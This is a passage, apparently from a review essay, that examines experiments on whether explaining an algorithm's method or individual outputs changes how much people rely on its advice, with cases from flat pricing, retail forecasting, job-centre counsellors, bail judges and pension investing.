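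This experiment also measured weight on advice, and the planned comparison again found no significant difference between the visible two-fact model (0.64) and the hidden eight-fact model (0.60). But the other visible group also averaged 0.64, while the other hidden group averaged only 0.55, so the pooled averages are 0.64 for the visible groups and about 0.58 for the hidden ones. A rough calculation from the published test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap. Seeing the internals may therefore have raised reliance a little here, though the small difference in the first experiment went the other way.

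In the judge-advisor design, people give a first answer before they see the advice so that researchers can measure reliance. In this case, asking for that answer seems to have removed the problem being measured. Most experiments on appropriate reliance ask for a first answer, so they may understate how much harm a visible model does in workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start.

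The fourth experiment separated the two explanations. It used only the two-fact model and dropped the step where people guessed the model's prediction, so that this guess could no longer act as an anchor. Half of the 800 participants saw a message beside the unusual flats saying that these flats might be outliers.

Without the message, people who could see inside the model priced the three-bathroom flat at $1.43 million, and people who couldn't priced it at $1.32 million. This $110,000 gap is nearly as large as the first experiment's, so anchoring on a guess of the model's prediction can't be the main cause. With the message, both groups answered $1.27 million. A second invented flat had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model predicted a price of $1.1 million. For that flat, the message narrowed the gap from $110,000 to $50,000, which was no longer statistically significant.

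The message also helped more than hiding the model did. It lowered the price for the first flat by $160,000 among people who could see the model. Hiding the model lowered the price by $110,000.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* treats this as support for overload, since the message drew attention to what people had overlooked. But the two-fact model displayed only three amounts, which is little to take in, while the eight-fact model displayed nine. If the quantity of detail were the cause, people should have done clearly worse with the longer list on the unusual flats, but the number of facts had no strong effect there. Overload fits the ordinary flats better, where people with the visible eight-fact model did worst on all three measures in the table. Even there, their prices were only about $16,000 less accurate than the best group's, or roughly 1% of the average price.

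Another possibility is that seeing the amounts made the wrong answer look justified. Three bathrooms at $350,000 each help explain a price of $1.5 million, and someone who can follow the arithmetic may stop asking whether the result makes sense. The message would help with this too, because telling people that a flat may be an outlier also suggests that the model may be wrong about it. The experiments didn't record what participants looked at or how they reasoned, so it's hard to tell the two explanations apart.

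### Telling people what the algorithm doesn't know

The model overpriced the three-bathroom flat because of how it combined the facts it had. The eight-fact version used the number of bedrooms and still priced the flat at $1.5 million. Models also make mistakes because they lack a fact, and a different disclosure can help with those mistakes.

Psychologists use the term *broken leg problem* for cases where a person has relevant information that a model lacks. Suppose a model is very good at predicting whether someone will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction. Similar cases are common at work. For example, one tool uses seven yes-or-no facts to predict whether a patient will return to hospital, while the doctor using it has the full medical record.

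Maya Balakrishnan, Kris Johnson Ferreira and Jordan Tong studied such cases in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They use the term *naïve advice weighting* for people's habit of giving an algorithm the same weight whether or not they have useful information of their own. In their first experiment, on demand forecasts, this habit raised prediction errors by 20–61%.

In a second experiment, people were told which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it turned them into a forecast. Prediction errors fell by 25%.

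A small example shows how a list of inputs can do this. Suppose a shop sells 100 crates of drinks in an ordinary week and 160 in a week with a street festival nearby. The planner knows when the festival is and how much it adds to sales, but underestimates ordinary sales by 20 crates. The algorithm predicts ordinary sales correctly, but its data may or may not include the festival.

| | Ordinary week | Festival, algorithm unaware | Festival, algorithm aware |
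|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Planner's own forecast | 80 | 140 | 140 |
| Halfway between them | 90 | 120 | 150 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus what it lacks | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 160 | 160 |

A planner who always moves halfway to the algorithm's forecast is 10 crates short in an ordinary week and 40 short when the algorithm misses the festival. No other fixed weight on the forecast eliminates both shortages. In the ordinary week the planner should follow the algorithm completely, but when it misses the festival, even ignoring it leaves the planner 20 short.

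The better method is to start from the algorithm's forecast and add the effect of whatever it left out:

$$\text{final forecast} = \text{algorithm's forecast} + \text{effect of what only the person knows}$$

To adjust the forecast correctly, the planner has to know whether it already includes the festival. Adding 60 crates is right if the festival was left out (second column), but if it was included (third column), the total becomes 220, which is worse than making no change. The planner can find this out from the list of inputs without understanding the calculation.

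The third experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* used an intervention that encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, and errors fell by 34%.

A list of inputs helps only people who know something useful, and the experimenters had made sure that participants sometimes did. The list can also mislead. If the algorithm's inputs include sales from the same week last year, and the festival took place that week too, the forecast already includes part of the festival's effect even though "festival" isn't on the list. Nor does a list of inputs help people catch errors like the overpriced bathrooms. Before they could begin, everyone in the first flat experiment had to answer a question about how many of the eight facts the model used.

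### Explanations that accompany each answer

Two experiments from 2026 give little support for the idea that explanations of single answers help people catch individual mistakes better than a fixed list of inputs does.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI then gave its own answer, and about half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had pushed that answer toward yes or no. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it right on only half of the cars.

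Over the twelve cars, people switched on average 0.6 times from a wrong answer to the AI's right one and 1.0 times from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, so the advice caused more errors than it corrected.

Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and how competent the AI was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. In the researchers' statistical model, finding the AI transparent had competing effects on how often people gave up right answers for wrong advice:

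- Among people who gave similar ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer right answers. The effect was −0.26, measured in standard deviations.
- People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent, and people who thought it competent gave up more right answers (+0.21).
- They also held the AI more responsible for the outcome, which again went with giving up more right answers (+0.22).

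The net effect was +0.17. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can prompt scrutiny while also persuading people that it is unnecessary.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, not the ratings, and people rated the AI after making their decisions. Someone who had often followed the AI might well call it competent to make sense of that choice. The protective effect is especially fragile (p = 0.045). The unadjusted correlation between rated transparency and giving up right answers is slightly positive, and it turns negative only after adjusting for two other ratings that overlap heavily with the transparency rating.

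The randomized comparison shows much less. The published correlations imply that, over the twelve cars, people who saw explanations switched to wrong advice about 0.3 more times on average than people who didn't, and to right advice about 0.1 more times. Chance could explain both differences.

Mishra and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a preregistered experiment on used-car prices, in which they recorded their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They had the same language model assess each car three times, once using only the photographs, once using only the specifications and once using both. Some participants saw only the answer based on both, and others saw all three answers.

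The two separate verdicts agreed on half of the cars and conflicted on the other half. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time in both halves. Agreement was therefore no sign that the AI was right, but people treated it as one:

| | Only combined verdict | All three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
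| Verdicts conflict: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflict: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people saw that the verdicts agreed, they followed more of the correct advice but caught fewer of the mistakes. Seeing a conflict did not change their behavior.

Written explanations made people follow correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time compared with 69.9% without explanations. They had no clear effect on how often people rejected wrong advice, which was 37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without.

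People deferred a good deal more with the richest display, which had all three verdicts and an explanation for each, than with the barest, but they were hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. With the barest display, they followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, a gap of 11.6 points. With the richest, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%, a gap of 12.8 points. The richest display raised accuracy by five points only because most of the advice was right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the richest display would lower their accuracy.

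Participants had some reason to trust agreement. Two assessments that agree are often more likely to be right, and nobody told participants that this was not so here or gave them feedback that would have shown it. But both verdicts came from one model, which could make the same mistake twice, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two separate appraisers.

It's less clear why people ignored conflicts. The display didn't explain what a conflict meant, and each explanation supported only its own verdict. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict, or showing the separate verdicts only when they disagree. The second option would remove the reassurance people get from seeing the verdicts agree, but it would help them catch errors only if conflicts predicted errors.

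### Clues to a particular mistake

A disclosure can help people catch mistakes only if it gives them information that differs between cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. The separate verdicts on cars varied from case to case, but by design their agreement was unrelated to correctness. The message about outliers appeared exactly where the model was badly wrong. A list of inputs never changes, but a person who compares it with what they know about this week's sales gets a different answer each time.

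Mishra and colleagues make a similar distinction in discussing their results. The verdicts and explanations described how the AI had reached its answer but gave people no new evidence about the car.

The flat model is a harder case because its internals did contain the clue. Anyone who thought about the figure of $350,000 per bathroom could work out that the model would overprice a small flat with three of them. Few participants seem to have made the connection, even with both the figure and the flat in front of them. To be useful, a clue also has to be noticed when people make their decision, and the message got them to notice.

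*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* suggests training a second model to detect unusual cases and warn people about them, asking people for their own estimate before they see the model's, and hiding the model's internals until someone asks to see them. The experiments give some support to the first two. But the warnings in the fourth experiment came from researchers who knew which flats the model would misprice. A real detector would miss some unusual cases and flag many harmless ones. People might learn to ignore its warnings, or take the absence of a warning as a sign that the model is right, much as they did with agreement between the verdicts on cars.

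Seeing the model's internals did help the researchers find its mistakes. They needed flats that it would misprice, and they designed some of them after noticing from its figures that it valued extra bathrooms far too highly. They were looking for a weakness, had time to think and didn't have to estimate prices. Participants had the same figures on the screen, but they had to price one flat after another.

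## Does the effect appear in real work and across fields?

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online workers who had never encountered the algorithm before and earned little by using it well. People who make the same decision every week know more about the subject, have colleagues to ask and have to live with the results. A description of the algorithm might matter less to them because they have better evidence to rely on, or more because experts are readier to dispute what the description reveals.

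### Two models at a fashion company

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment with staff who decide how many of each product a fashion company sends to each of its shops, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. The company was Tapestry, whose brands are Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, according to Brown's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. The study was released as a working paper, and a version for managers later appeared in *Harvard Business Review*, according to Georgetown University's *Harvard Business Review published a new article*.

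For half of the decisions, staff got a recommendation from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which they could understand. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model they couldn't understand, which used sixteen weeks of sales and accounted for promotions and holidays.

When staff felt very uncertain, they accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often than those of the simple average, and did better at the task. The two models performed similarly, so the difference probably came from how staff used the advice. Where staff overruled the simple average, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less money.

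The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions, and arrived at two explanations. They call the first *overconfident troubleshooting*, in which people reject a recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the process behind it. When the average produced a surprising number, staff looked into how it had arisen and made up a story connecting the sales figures to the recommendation, which gave them a reason to overrule it. They could not analyze the machine-learning model's recommendations in this way.

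The second explanation is *social proof*, the tendency to take guidance from other people when a situation is unclear. Staff were reassured to know that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. According to Brown, the researchers think the effect depended both on colleagues having worked on the model and on nobody being able to interrogate it.

Trust based on who made a tool also appeared in a very different setting. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a study in which Cech and Wagner worked with residents of a Vienna neighbourhood on a tool that shows people their carbon footprint. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation did little to change how residents felt about the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had built it and no company was trying to profit from it.

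We can't tell from the Tapestry result how much of the difference came from staff being able to see how a model works, because the two models also differed in their method, their data, the people who had worked on them and their recommendations. The Cologne experiments avoided this problem by describing the same forecast in two ways. An average of three weeks' sales is also the kind of method that people in those experiments tended to find too simple, so staff might have overruled it for that reason alone, without any troubleshooting.

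Some of the overruling may have been sensible. The average didn't account for promotions, so a planner with good judgement would overrule it before a big promotion but accept the machine-learning model's recommendation. That planner would look biased against the simpler model. The two models could still perform equally well overall if the average did better in ordinary weeks.

Overruling the average reduced sales. If the staff had done so mainly when they had relevant information it left out, sales should have gone up. The bad interventions must therefore have outweighed the good ones, although there may have been plenty of good ones. The interviews make overconfidence a plausible reason for the interventions, but ten decision makers explaining their own past choices can't show how often it was the real one.

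### One algorithm, explained in different ways

An online experiment removes most of these complications by giving everyone the same algorithm. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had 609 people run an imaginary bread shop. Each day, participants ordered loaves before knowing how many customers would want, so they risked losing sales if they ordered too few and wasting bread if they ordered too many. Operations researchers call this the *newsvendor problem*.

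In 30 of the rounds, participants chose a quantity, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and then either kept their own number or switched to the algorithm's. Some participants learned nothing specific about the algorithm. Others read why it does what it does, saw a decision tree showing step by step how it arrives at a quantity, or got both. Demand ranged from 450 to 550 loaves for half of the participants and from 50 to 950 for the other half.

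| Share of rounds in which people took the recommendation | Stable demand | Variable demand | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specific information | 40.1% | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| Why it works as it does | 41.7% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| How it works, step by step | 29.9% | 46.1% | 37.9% |
| Both | 33.5% | 37.8% | 35.7% |

(The published overall figure for the step-by-step group is 39.9%, but this must be a misprint. The figures for stable and variable demand average to 37.9%, and only that number fits the published significance tests.)

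People who saw the steps used the advice less, but people who read only about the reasons behind it did not. Compared with people who got no specific information, the drop was significant for those who got both explanations (p = 0.015) and borderline for those who saw only the steps (p = 0.074). Combined, the two groups that saw the steps used the advice about 9 points less than the two that didn't, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance.

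This is good evidence that learning how an algorithm works can reduce reliance on it even when its data, recommendations and makers stay the same. Altintas and colleagues propose that the cause is *computational overconfidence*, meaning that people who see the calculation think they could do it better themselves. DeStefano and colleagues suspected something similar of the Tapestry staff, but in both cases this is an interpretation. People might instead rely on the algorithm less because they see its steps and find them crude.

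Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm would have. On average, people could have made 27% more profit by always following the algorithm when demand varied widely, but only 3% more when demand was stable. So with stable demand, people who thought they could choose a quantity about as well as the algorithm were nearly right.

In this experiment, the effect of seeing the steps showed no sign of depending on uncertainty, though it apparently did at Tapestry. Across the two groups who saw the steps, use of the advice fell by about 8 points whether demand was stable or variable. The researchers suggest that seeing the steps puts people off mostly when demand is stable, but that holds only for the people who saw the steps alone, whose use fell by 10 points with stable demand and 4 with variable demand. Among people who got both explanations, it fell by 7 points with stable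 demand and 12 with variable demand.

Uncertainty had a different effect. Among everyone who got advice, people facing variable demand used it in 48% of rounds, and people facing stable demand used it in 38%. But trust in the AI, rated on a seven-point scale, fell from 4.5 to 3.8 with variable demand and rose from 4.4 to 4.8 with stable demand. A questionnaire about trust can therefore badly mislead researchers about how much people rely on an algorithm. It isn't irrational to rely on the algorithm more and trust it less, because when demand varies, even the best order often turns out badly, but one's own guess would have turned out worse.

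### Counsellors at job centres

Neither retail experiment was designed to measure how often people followed incorrect advice. Rarer evidence comes from a public employment service in the European Union, where officials assessed real people and researchers later checked who had been right.

When someone in this country loses their job, a counsellor has to judge how likely they are to stay unemployed for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres had help from a model trained on 95 facts, most of them about the job-seeker. It rated each person's risk as low, medium or high, and counsellors could keep the rating or replace it. At three centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six facts that had mattered most to each rating. At the other three, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and a risk score.

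These were explanations of single answers. A counsellor might read, for example, that a candidate's age and college education had pushed the risk up.

The explanations seem to have changed little on average. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reports a small rise in counsellors' confidence and a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions.

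The explanations did harm in one group of cases, which the average did not show. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, looked for facts that moved the model's and the counsellors' ratings in opposite directions, and found one, a college education. It tended to raise the model's estimate of the risk of long-term unemployment and lower the counsellors'. For the 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk, the researchers then compared the final assessments with what had happened to the candidates by December 2021.

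The table shows how much the explanations changed the accuracy of these assessments, in percentage points. I calculated the figures by adding up the published regression coefficients. The right-hand column covers cases where college education was among the six facts that the counsellor saw, or would have seen with an explanation.

| Effect of showing explanations on accuracy | College not among the six facts | College among the six facts |
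|---|---|---|
| All high-risk ratings | −3.5 | −13.9 |
| Ratings that counsellors kept | −2.4 | −7.3 |
| Ratings that counsellors overrode | +2.3 | −19.2 |

(In the left-hand column, the overall loss is bigger than the change in either row below it. This probably means that counsellors with explanations overrode more ratings, since overriding usually made the assessment worse.)

These figures also allow a rough test of discernment. A counsellor who keeps a high-risk rating is right if the candidate stays unemployed, and one who overrides it is right if the candidate finds work. So if we add the accuracy of the kept ratings to the accuracy of the overridden ones and subtract 100%, we get

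$$\text{discernment} = \text{long-term unemployment among kept} - \text{long-term unemployment among overridden}$$

If counsellors overrode ratings at random, both groups would stay unemployed equally often and the difference would be zero. The difference grows as counsellors get better at choosing which ratings to override.

In cases without the college explanation, showing the six facts barely changed this difference (−2.4 + 2.3 = −0.1 points). In cases with it, the difference started about 26 points larger and shrank by about 26 points, so the explanations eliminated the whole advantage.

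This makes the counsellors' belief about graduates look better than one might expect. Counsellors who saw no explanation were unusually good at choosing which of these ratings to override. They could see the candidate's details and presumably weighed several together. When the screen named college education as a reason for the high rating, the counsellors may have focused on disputing that reason and paid less attention to the other details. Wan and colleagues propose roughly this mechanism, which they call causal overattribution. If it's right, the explanation did harm by narrowing the counsellors' attention.

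The results are less certain than the published significance levels suggest. The researchers randomized job centres, not counsellors, and there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even the most extreme result possible would therefore turn up by chance at least one time in 20. Counsellors also chose which ratings to override, so the last two rows of the accuracy table don't compare exactly similar cases. Finally, the researchers inferred what counsellors believed about graduates from which ratings counsellors at the comparison centres had changed, rather than by asking them.

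Differences between the centres still do not easily explain the result, because they would have to show up mainly in cases where college education was among the six facts, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) looked at confidence. They identified the seven facts, such as age or a contract that had ended, that best predicted counsellors' final ratings, and counted how many appeared among the six facts in each explanation. Explanations with four or more of the seven raised confidence by 0.28 points on a five-point scale compared with those that had none, but by only 0.03 points compared with those that had two or fewer, so there was little effect except in the extreme comparison.

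Counsellors felt surer when an explanation matched what they already thought. But an explanation shows only which facts affected the model's rating, and these can fit a counsellor's habits whether or not the rating is right, so the match is not independent confirmation. Wan and colleagues give the example of an employer considering two applicants for whom the model makes identical predictions, one recommended because of a PhD and the other because of an online certificate. An employer who values PhDs will feel surer about the first.

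The two papers propose remedies that go beyond explaining single ratings: teaching counsellors how the model works in general and where it falls short, telling them why a fact such as college education goes with higher risk in the data, and showing them how their past candidates fared, which is feedback they did not get. The experiment included none of these. The last seems the most promising, because a counsellor who sees which overrides turned out badly can correct mistaken beliefs and keep sound ones.

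### Judges and a risk score

The Public Safety Assessment, which many American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, uses a simple, public algorithm. It assigns points for nine facts, such as age and past failures to appear in court, and converts the points into a recommendation.

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, interviewed eight sitting judges who worked in districts that use the score and averaged 16 years on the bench. The judges talked through their reasoning about invented defendants based on real cases. They saw the recommendation, made a decision, and then saw *counterfactual explanations*, which describe small changes to the inputs that would have changed the output. One explanation might be that the model would recommend lighter supervision if the defendant had one fewer conviction.

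The researchers hoped that judges would use these to see how fragile a recommendation was. If a trivial change to someone's record would flip the recommendation, a judge might give it less weight or ask what the decisive conviction was for.

This didn't happen with any of the eight judges. At first they mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them because they saw their job as judging the defendant in front of them. Coaching the judges on what the explanations contained and how to use them made no difference.

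The judges had information about the model but read it as information about the defendant. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is responsible. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but they don't ask how the case would look if the defendant had been someone else.

The study included only eight judges, who each considered four or five cases, so it can't show how often this happens. It also had no comparison group and no right answers to score the judges against. It does suggest that experience may not help people use an explanation, and can lead them to read it in a way its designers didn't anticipate.

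Few controlled studies compare officials who learn how a risk score works with officials who don't. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its researchers believe is the first randomized trial of risk scores with a real judge, who received the Public Safety Assessment only in randomly chosen cases. The trial measures how the score affects decisions, but not how explaining the score would affect them. Of the studies here, only the one with job-centre counsellors compared officials with and without explanations, and it explained individual ratings rather than the method behind them.

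### Pensions and diagnoses

In finance, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short written rationale changes how far people follow an AI's recommendation. The participants were 400 South Korean employees who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. They divided an imaginary pension among eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI, and could then revise their own. They earned a larger bonus if their portfolio did better in a simulation.

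Each participant received advice from one of two language models, which had recommended different portfolios from the same information. One put 30% of the money in a very risky product, while the other favoured safer products and put no more than 20% in any product. Half the participants also read a paragraph about how the portfolio balanced growth and stability.

Because the advice was randomly assigned, Choi and colleagues could measure its influence without knowing which portfolio is best. They measured *pass-through*, the share of the difference between the two recommendations that appeared in people's final choices. A value of 0 would mean that people ended up with the same portfolios whichever advice they got, and 1 would mean that their portfolios differed as much as the recommendations did.

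Pass-through was 0.32 without the rationale and 0.41 with it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a decrease of 0.04 to an increase of 0.22, so a sizeable effect is still possible.

A higher figure wouldn't have been a good result in itself. Each rationale supported only the portfolio it came with, so if the text had any effect, it made cautious advice more influential for one group and risky advice more influential for another. It couldn't help anyone work out which portfolio suited them. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their expected return for that risk.

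It would have been more useful to disclose how often each model gave its recommendation. The researchers had asked each model the same question 100 times to find its most common answer. For one model this was the cautious portfolio, which it recommended only 16 times. For the other it was the risky portfolio, recommended 32 times. People who knew that the AI would usually have recommended something else might well have treated its advice as one option among several, whereas a smooth paragraph about balance makes the advice seem settled.

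The study didn't test whether investors would react to hearing that a method is simple or complex, because everyone knew only that an AI had produced the advice. Earlier research on robo-advisers, services that build or manage portfolios automatically, mostly concerns the effects of getting the service rather than of hearing how it works. For example, Choi and colleagues cite evidence that such services improve diversification and make investors pay more attention to their savings.

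Some evidence from medicine suggests the opposite of the Tapestry result. Wan and colleagues cite research by Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina on professionals who use AI for diagnosis, in which opacity could reduce trust by leaving people more uncertain. Altintas and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge as evidence that people rely more on a transparent model in clinical diagnosis.

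The difference may lie in what people can do with an opaque answer. A planner who doubts a recommended quantity can accept it and see how sales go, but a doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan has to decide whether the reading is right for one patient, and often has to justify that decision to others. With no reasons to examine, the doctor may feel safer ignoring the AI.

Relying more on an AI system doesn't necessarily make clinicians' diagnoses more accurate. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called it a "false hope" to expect current explanation methods to improve decisions about individual patients. Testing this would require trials that compare the accuracy of clinicians' diagnoses with and without the explanation.

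### What an average over many studies hides

Results point in different directions, but a meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis estimates the average correlation between explainability and trust. They searched for studies published between 2017 and 2024, found 1,305 records and pooled the 90 that met their criteria. The correlation was about 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22. This is usually considered a weak relationship, with one quantity accounting for about 4% of the variation in the other.

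Roughly 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. Based on the published estimate of how large those differences are, the true correlation between explainability and trust in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. By this estimate, explainability rarely goes with lower trust, which seems to conflict with the Tapestry and bread-shop results.

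Differences in what the studies measured explain much of the apparent conflict. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. In the bread-shop experiment, trust and reliance moved in opposite directions, so a correlation with trust is weak evidence of whether people will follow the advice.

Many of the correlations may not show an effect of explanations. To be included, studies had to report survey statistics, such as the reliability of their rating scales, so many of them probably asked the same people how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it. People who like a product tend to rate it highly on both, which could produce a correlation of 0.2 even if explaining the system had no effect.

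Even a perfect average of randomized experiments on reliance would be hard to use, because disclosure can raise or lower reliance depending on what people learn. In the first Cologne experiment, hearing that the forecast was an average reduced the weight people gave it by 13 points, and hearing that it came from a neural network raised it by 6. Pooling the two results would suggest that "transparency" reduces the weight by about 3 points. A company whose tool takes averages would then expect only a quarter of the likely loss, and a company whose tool uses a neural network would expect a loss when it should expect a gain.

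An average can also hide differences within one study. Averaging the bread-shop explanations would give an effect of about −5 points, but explaining the algorithm's purpose had no negative effect, while explaining both its purpose and its steps reduced use by almost 10 points. At the job centres, the average effect was negligible, but accuracy fell sharply in cases where the explanation mentioned college.

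There is also a case against averaging trust at all. Rudin and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, argue that interpretable models don't necessarily increase trust and may well reduce it, since their purpose is to let people find out whether trust is deserved. A good explanation of a bad model should lower trust in it, but in a pooled correlation that would be scored as a failure, and an explanation that made people trust a bad model would be scored as a success. A more useful pooled analysis would group experiments by what they revealed to participants and report, for each group, how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

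## Why would complexity change deference?

A description of a method can raise reliance in one experiment and lower it in another, so a good explanation has to predict when each will happen. Information overload and overconfident troubleshooting apply to people who look at a model's workings, so they don't explain why people would follow a forecast more closely after only hearing that it came from a neural network. Researchers have suggested other causes: the method may differ from what people expected, or people may take complexity as a sign of competence, feel they understand more than they do, or be in awe of what they can't explain. People may also be reasoning sensibly from what little they know.

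### Violated expectations

People may trust an algorithm less if its description doesn't match their existing idea of what an algorithm is. Logg and colleagues asked 226 people, about a third of them MBA students, to define the word. Of the answers, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation; 26% described a step-by-step procedure; and 14% described logic or a formula.

An average fits all of these definitions, so people should see it as an algorithm. They might still be surprised by how little calculation it involves, but the survey didn't measure how complex they expect an algorithm to be, and the Cologne participants rated complexity too late for the ratings to show any surprise.

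The best-known experiment on expectations, Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), grew out of an incident in a university class where some teaching assistants had marked more harshly than others. Students calmed down when the instructor promised to correct for this statistically, then became upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades. Kizilcec tested the same sequence in an online course where students graded each other's essays. The 103 participants first graded their own essay, then received a grade that an algorithm had calculated from their peers' marks.

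One group read only that the grade came from their peers. Another also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for harsh, easy and inaccurate graders. A third got this explanation plus the individual marks and the adjustments. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, was as follows:

| | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Procedure explained | 3.70 | 3.72 |
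| Procedure, marks and adjustments | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed students who had read how the system worked trusted it about as much as the other students did, but those who had also seen the raw marks trusted it less. Kizilcec suggests that people look for a justification when a result disappoints them, and that a fair procedure provides one, while raw marks confuse them or draw their attention back to the bad result.

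The evidence for this is weak. Each figure in the table comes from only about 15 to 20 people, and a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the rise from 3.02 to 3.72. The trust score also included a question about how well people understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score just by informing them. The experiment measured what people said about a grade they couldn't change, so we can't infer much about reliance from it.

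The expectation in this study was also about the result, not the method. The closest parallel is probably at Tapestry, where staff looked into the simple average when it produced a surprising number. A description may matter most when the advice looks wrong, because people then have a reason to use the description.

The plateau curve shows no sign that people rely less on a method when it is more complex than they expected, as they would if any mismatch with expectations reduced reliance. Violated expectations could therefore explain the curve only if people mind when a method is simpler than expected but not when it is more complex. In that case, their belief that complex methods are better would explain most of the effect.

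### Complexity as a sign of competence

Someone who can't judge a method directly has to rely on other signs of quality, such as how difficult it looks. A method that looks difficult suggests that an expert built it, or at least that somebody put a lot of effort into it.

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings made the explanations more satisfying to people who weren't experts in neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad.

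In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tried something similar with mathematics. The 200 participants, who all had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research, judged the quality of two studies, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, from their abstracts. One abstract, chosen at random, contained an extra sentence from an unrelated paper. Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) reproduces the sentence, which presented an equation as a model of "sequential effects" and made no sense in context.

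Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher. The effect didn't appear among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, roughly as Eriksson had predicted.

Eriksson mentions two possible explanations for this in a passage that Drum (2012) quotes in *How technical sounding nonsense can boost your career prospects*. People without mathematical training may be unable to tell that the equation is meaningless. Or people in every field may be impressed by whatever they don't understand, in which case mathematicians would be impressed by obscure philosophy. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used only mathematics.

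Both studies measured how good people thought an argument was, not whether they acted on it. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that people rely more on language models they see as more competent. Participants played a trivia game in which they saw how confident a model sounded but not its answer. They could rely on the model, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look up the answer later, for no points.

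In one of the experiments, 50 people played with two versions of the model. The only difference was that one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The researchers grouped participants by how much the greetings had changed their view of the model's competence. Groups with a better view of its competence also relied on it more (correlation 0.96), and reliance differed by about 30% between groups. Ratings of the model's warmth and human likeness also correlated with reliance, but competence mattered most when all three were considered together.

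These figures probably make the effect look stronger than it is. A correlation between group averages is usually much higher than one between individuals, because averaging removes most of the variation. As in the Cologne experiments, the ratings may also partly reflect decisions people had already made. The researchers varied only the greeting, which raised rated competence by 8% on average and reliance by less than 2%.

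There is separate evidence that technical material can make work look better to people who can't evaluate it, and that people rely more on models that seem competent. It is less clear whether a complex method raises reliance by seeming more competent. In the first Cologne experiment, lower expectations partly explained why people relied less on the average, but higher expectations didn't explain why they relied more on the neural network.

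Experimenters can also introduce this cue without meaning to study it. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues reused a description from the original work on algorithm aversion: "This is a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts." People who choose the algorithm after reading this description may be responding to the praise.

### The illusion of understanding

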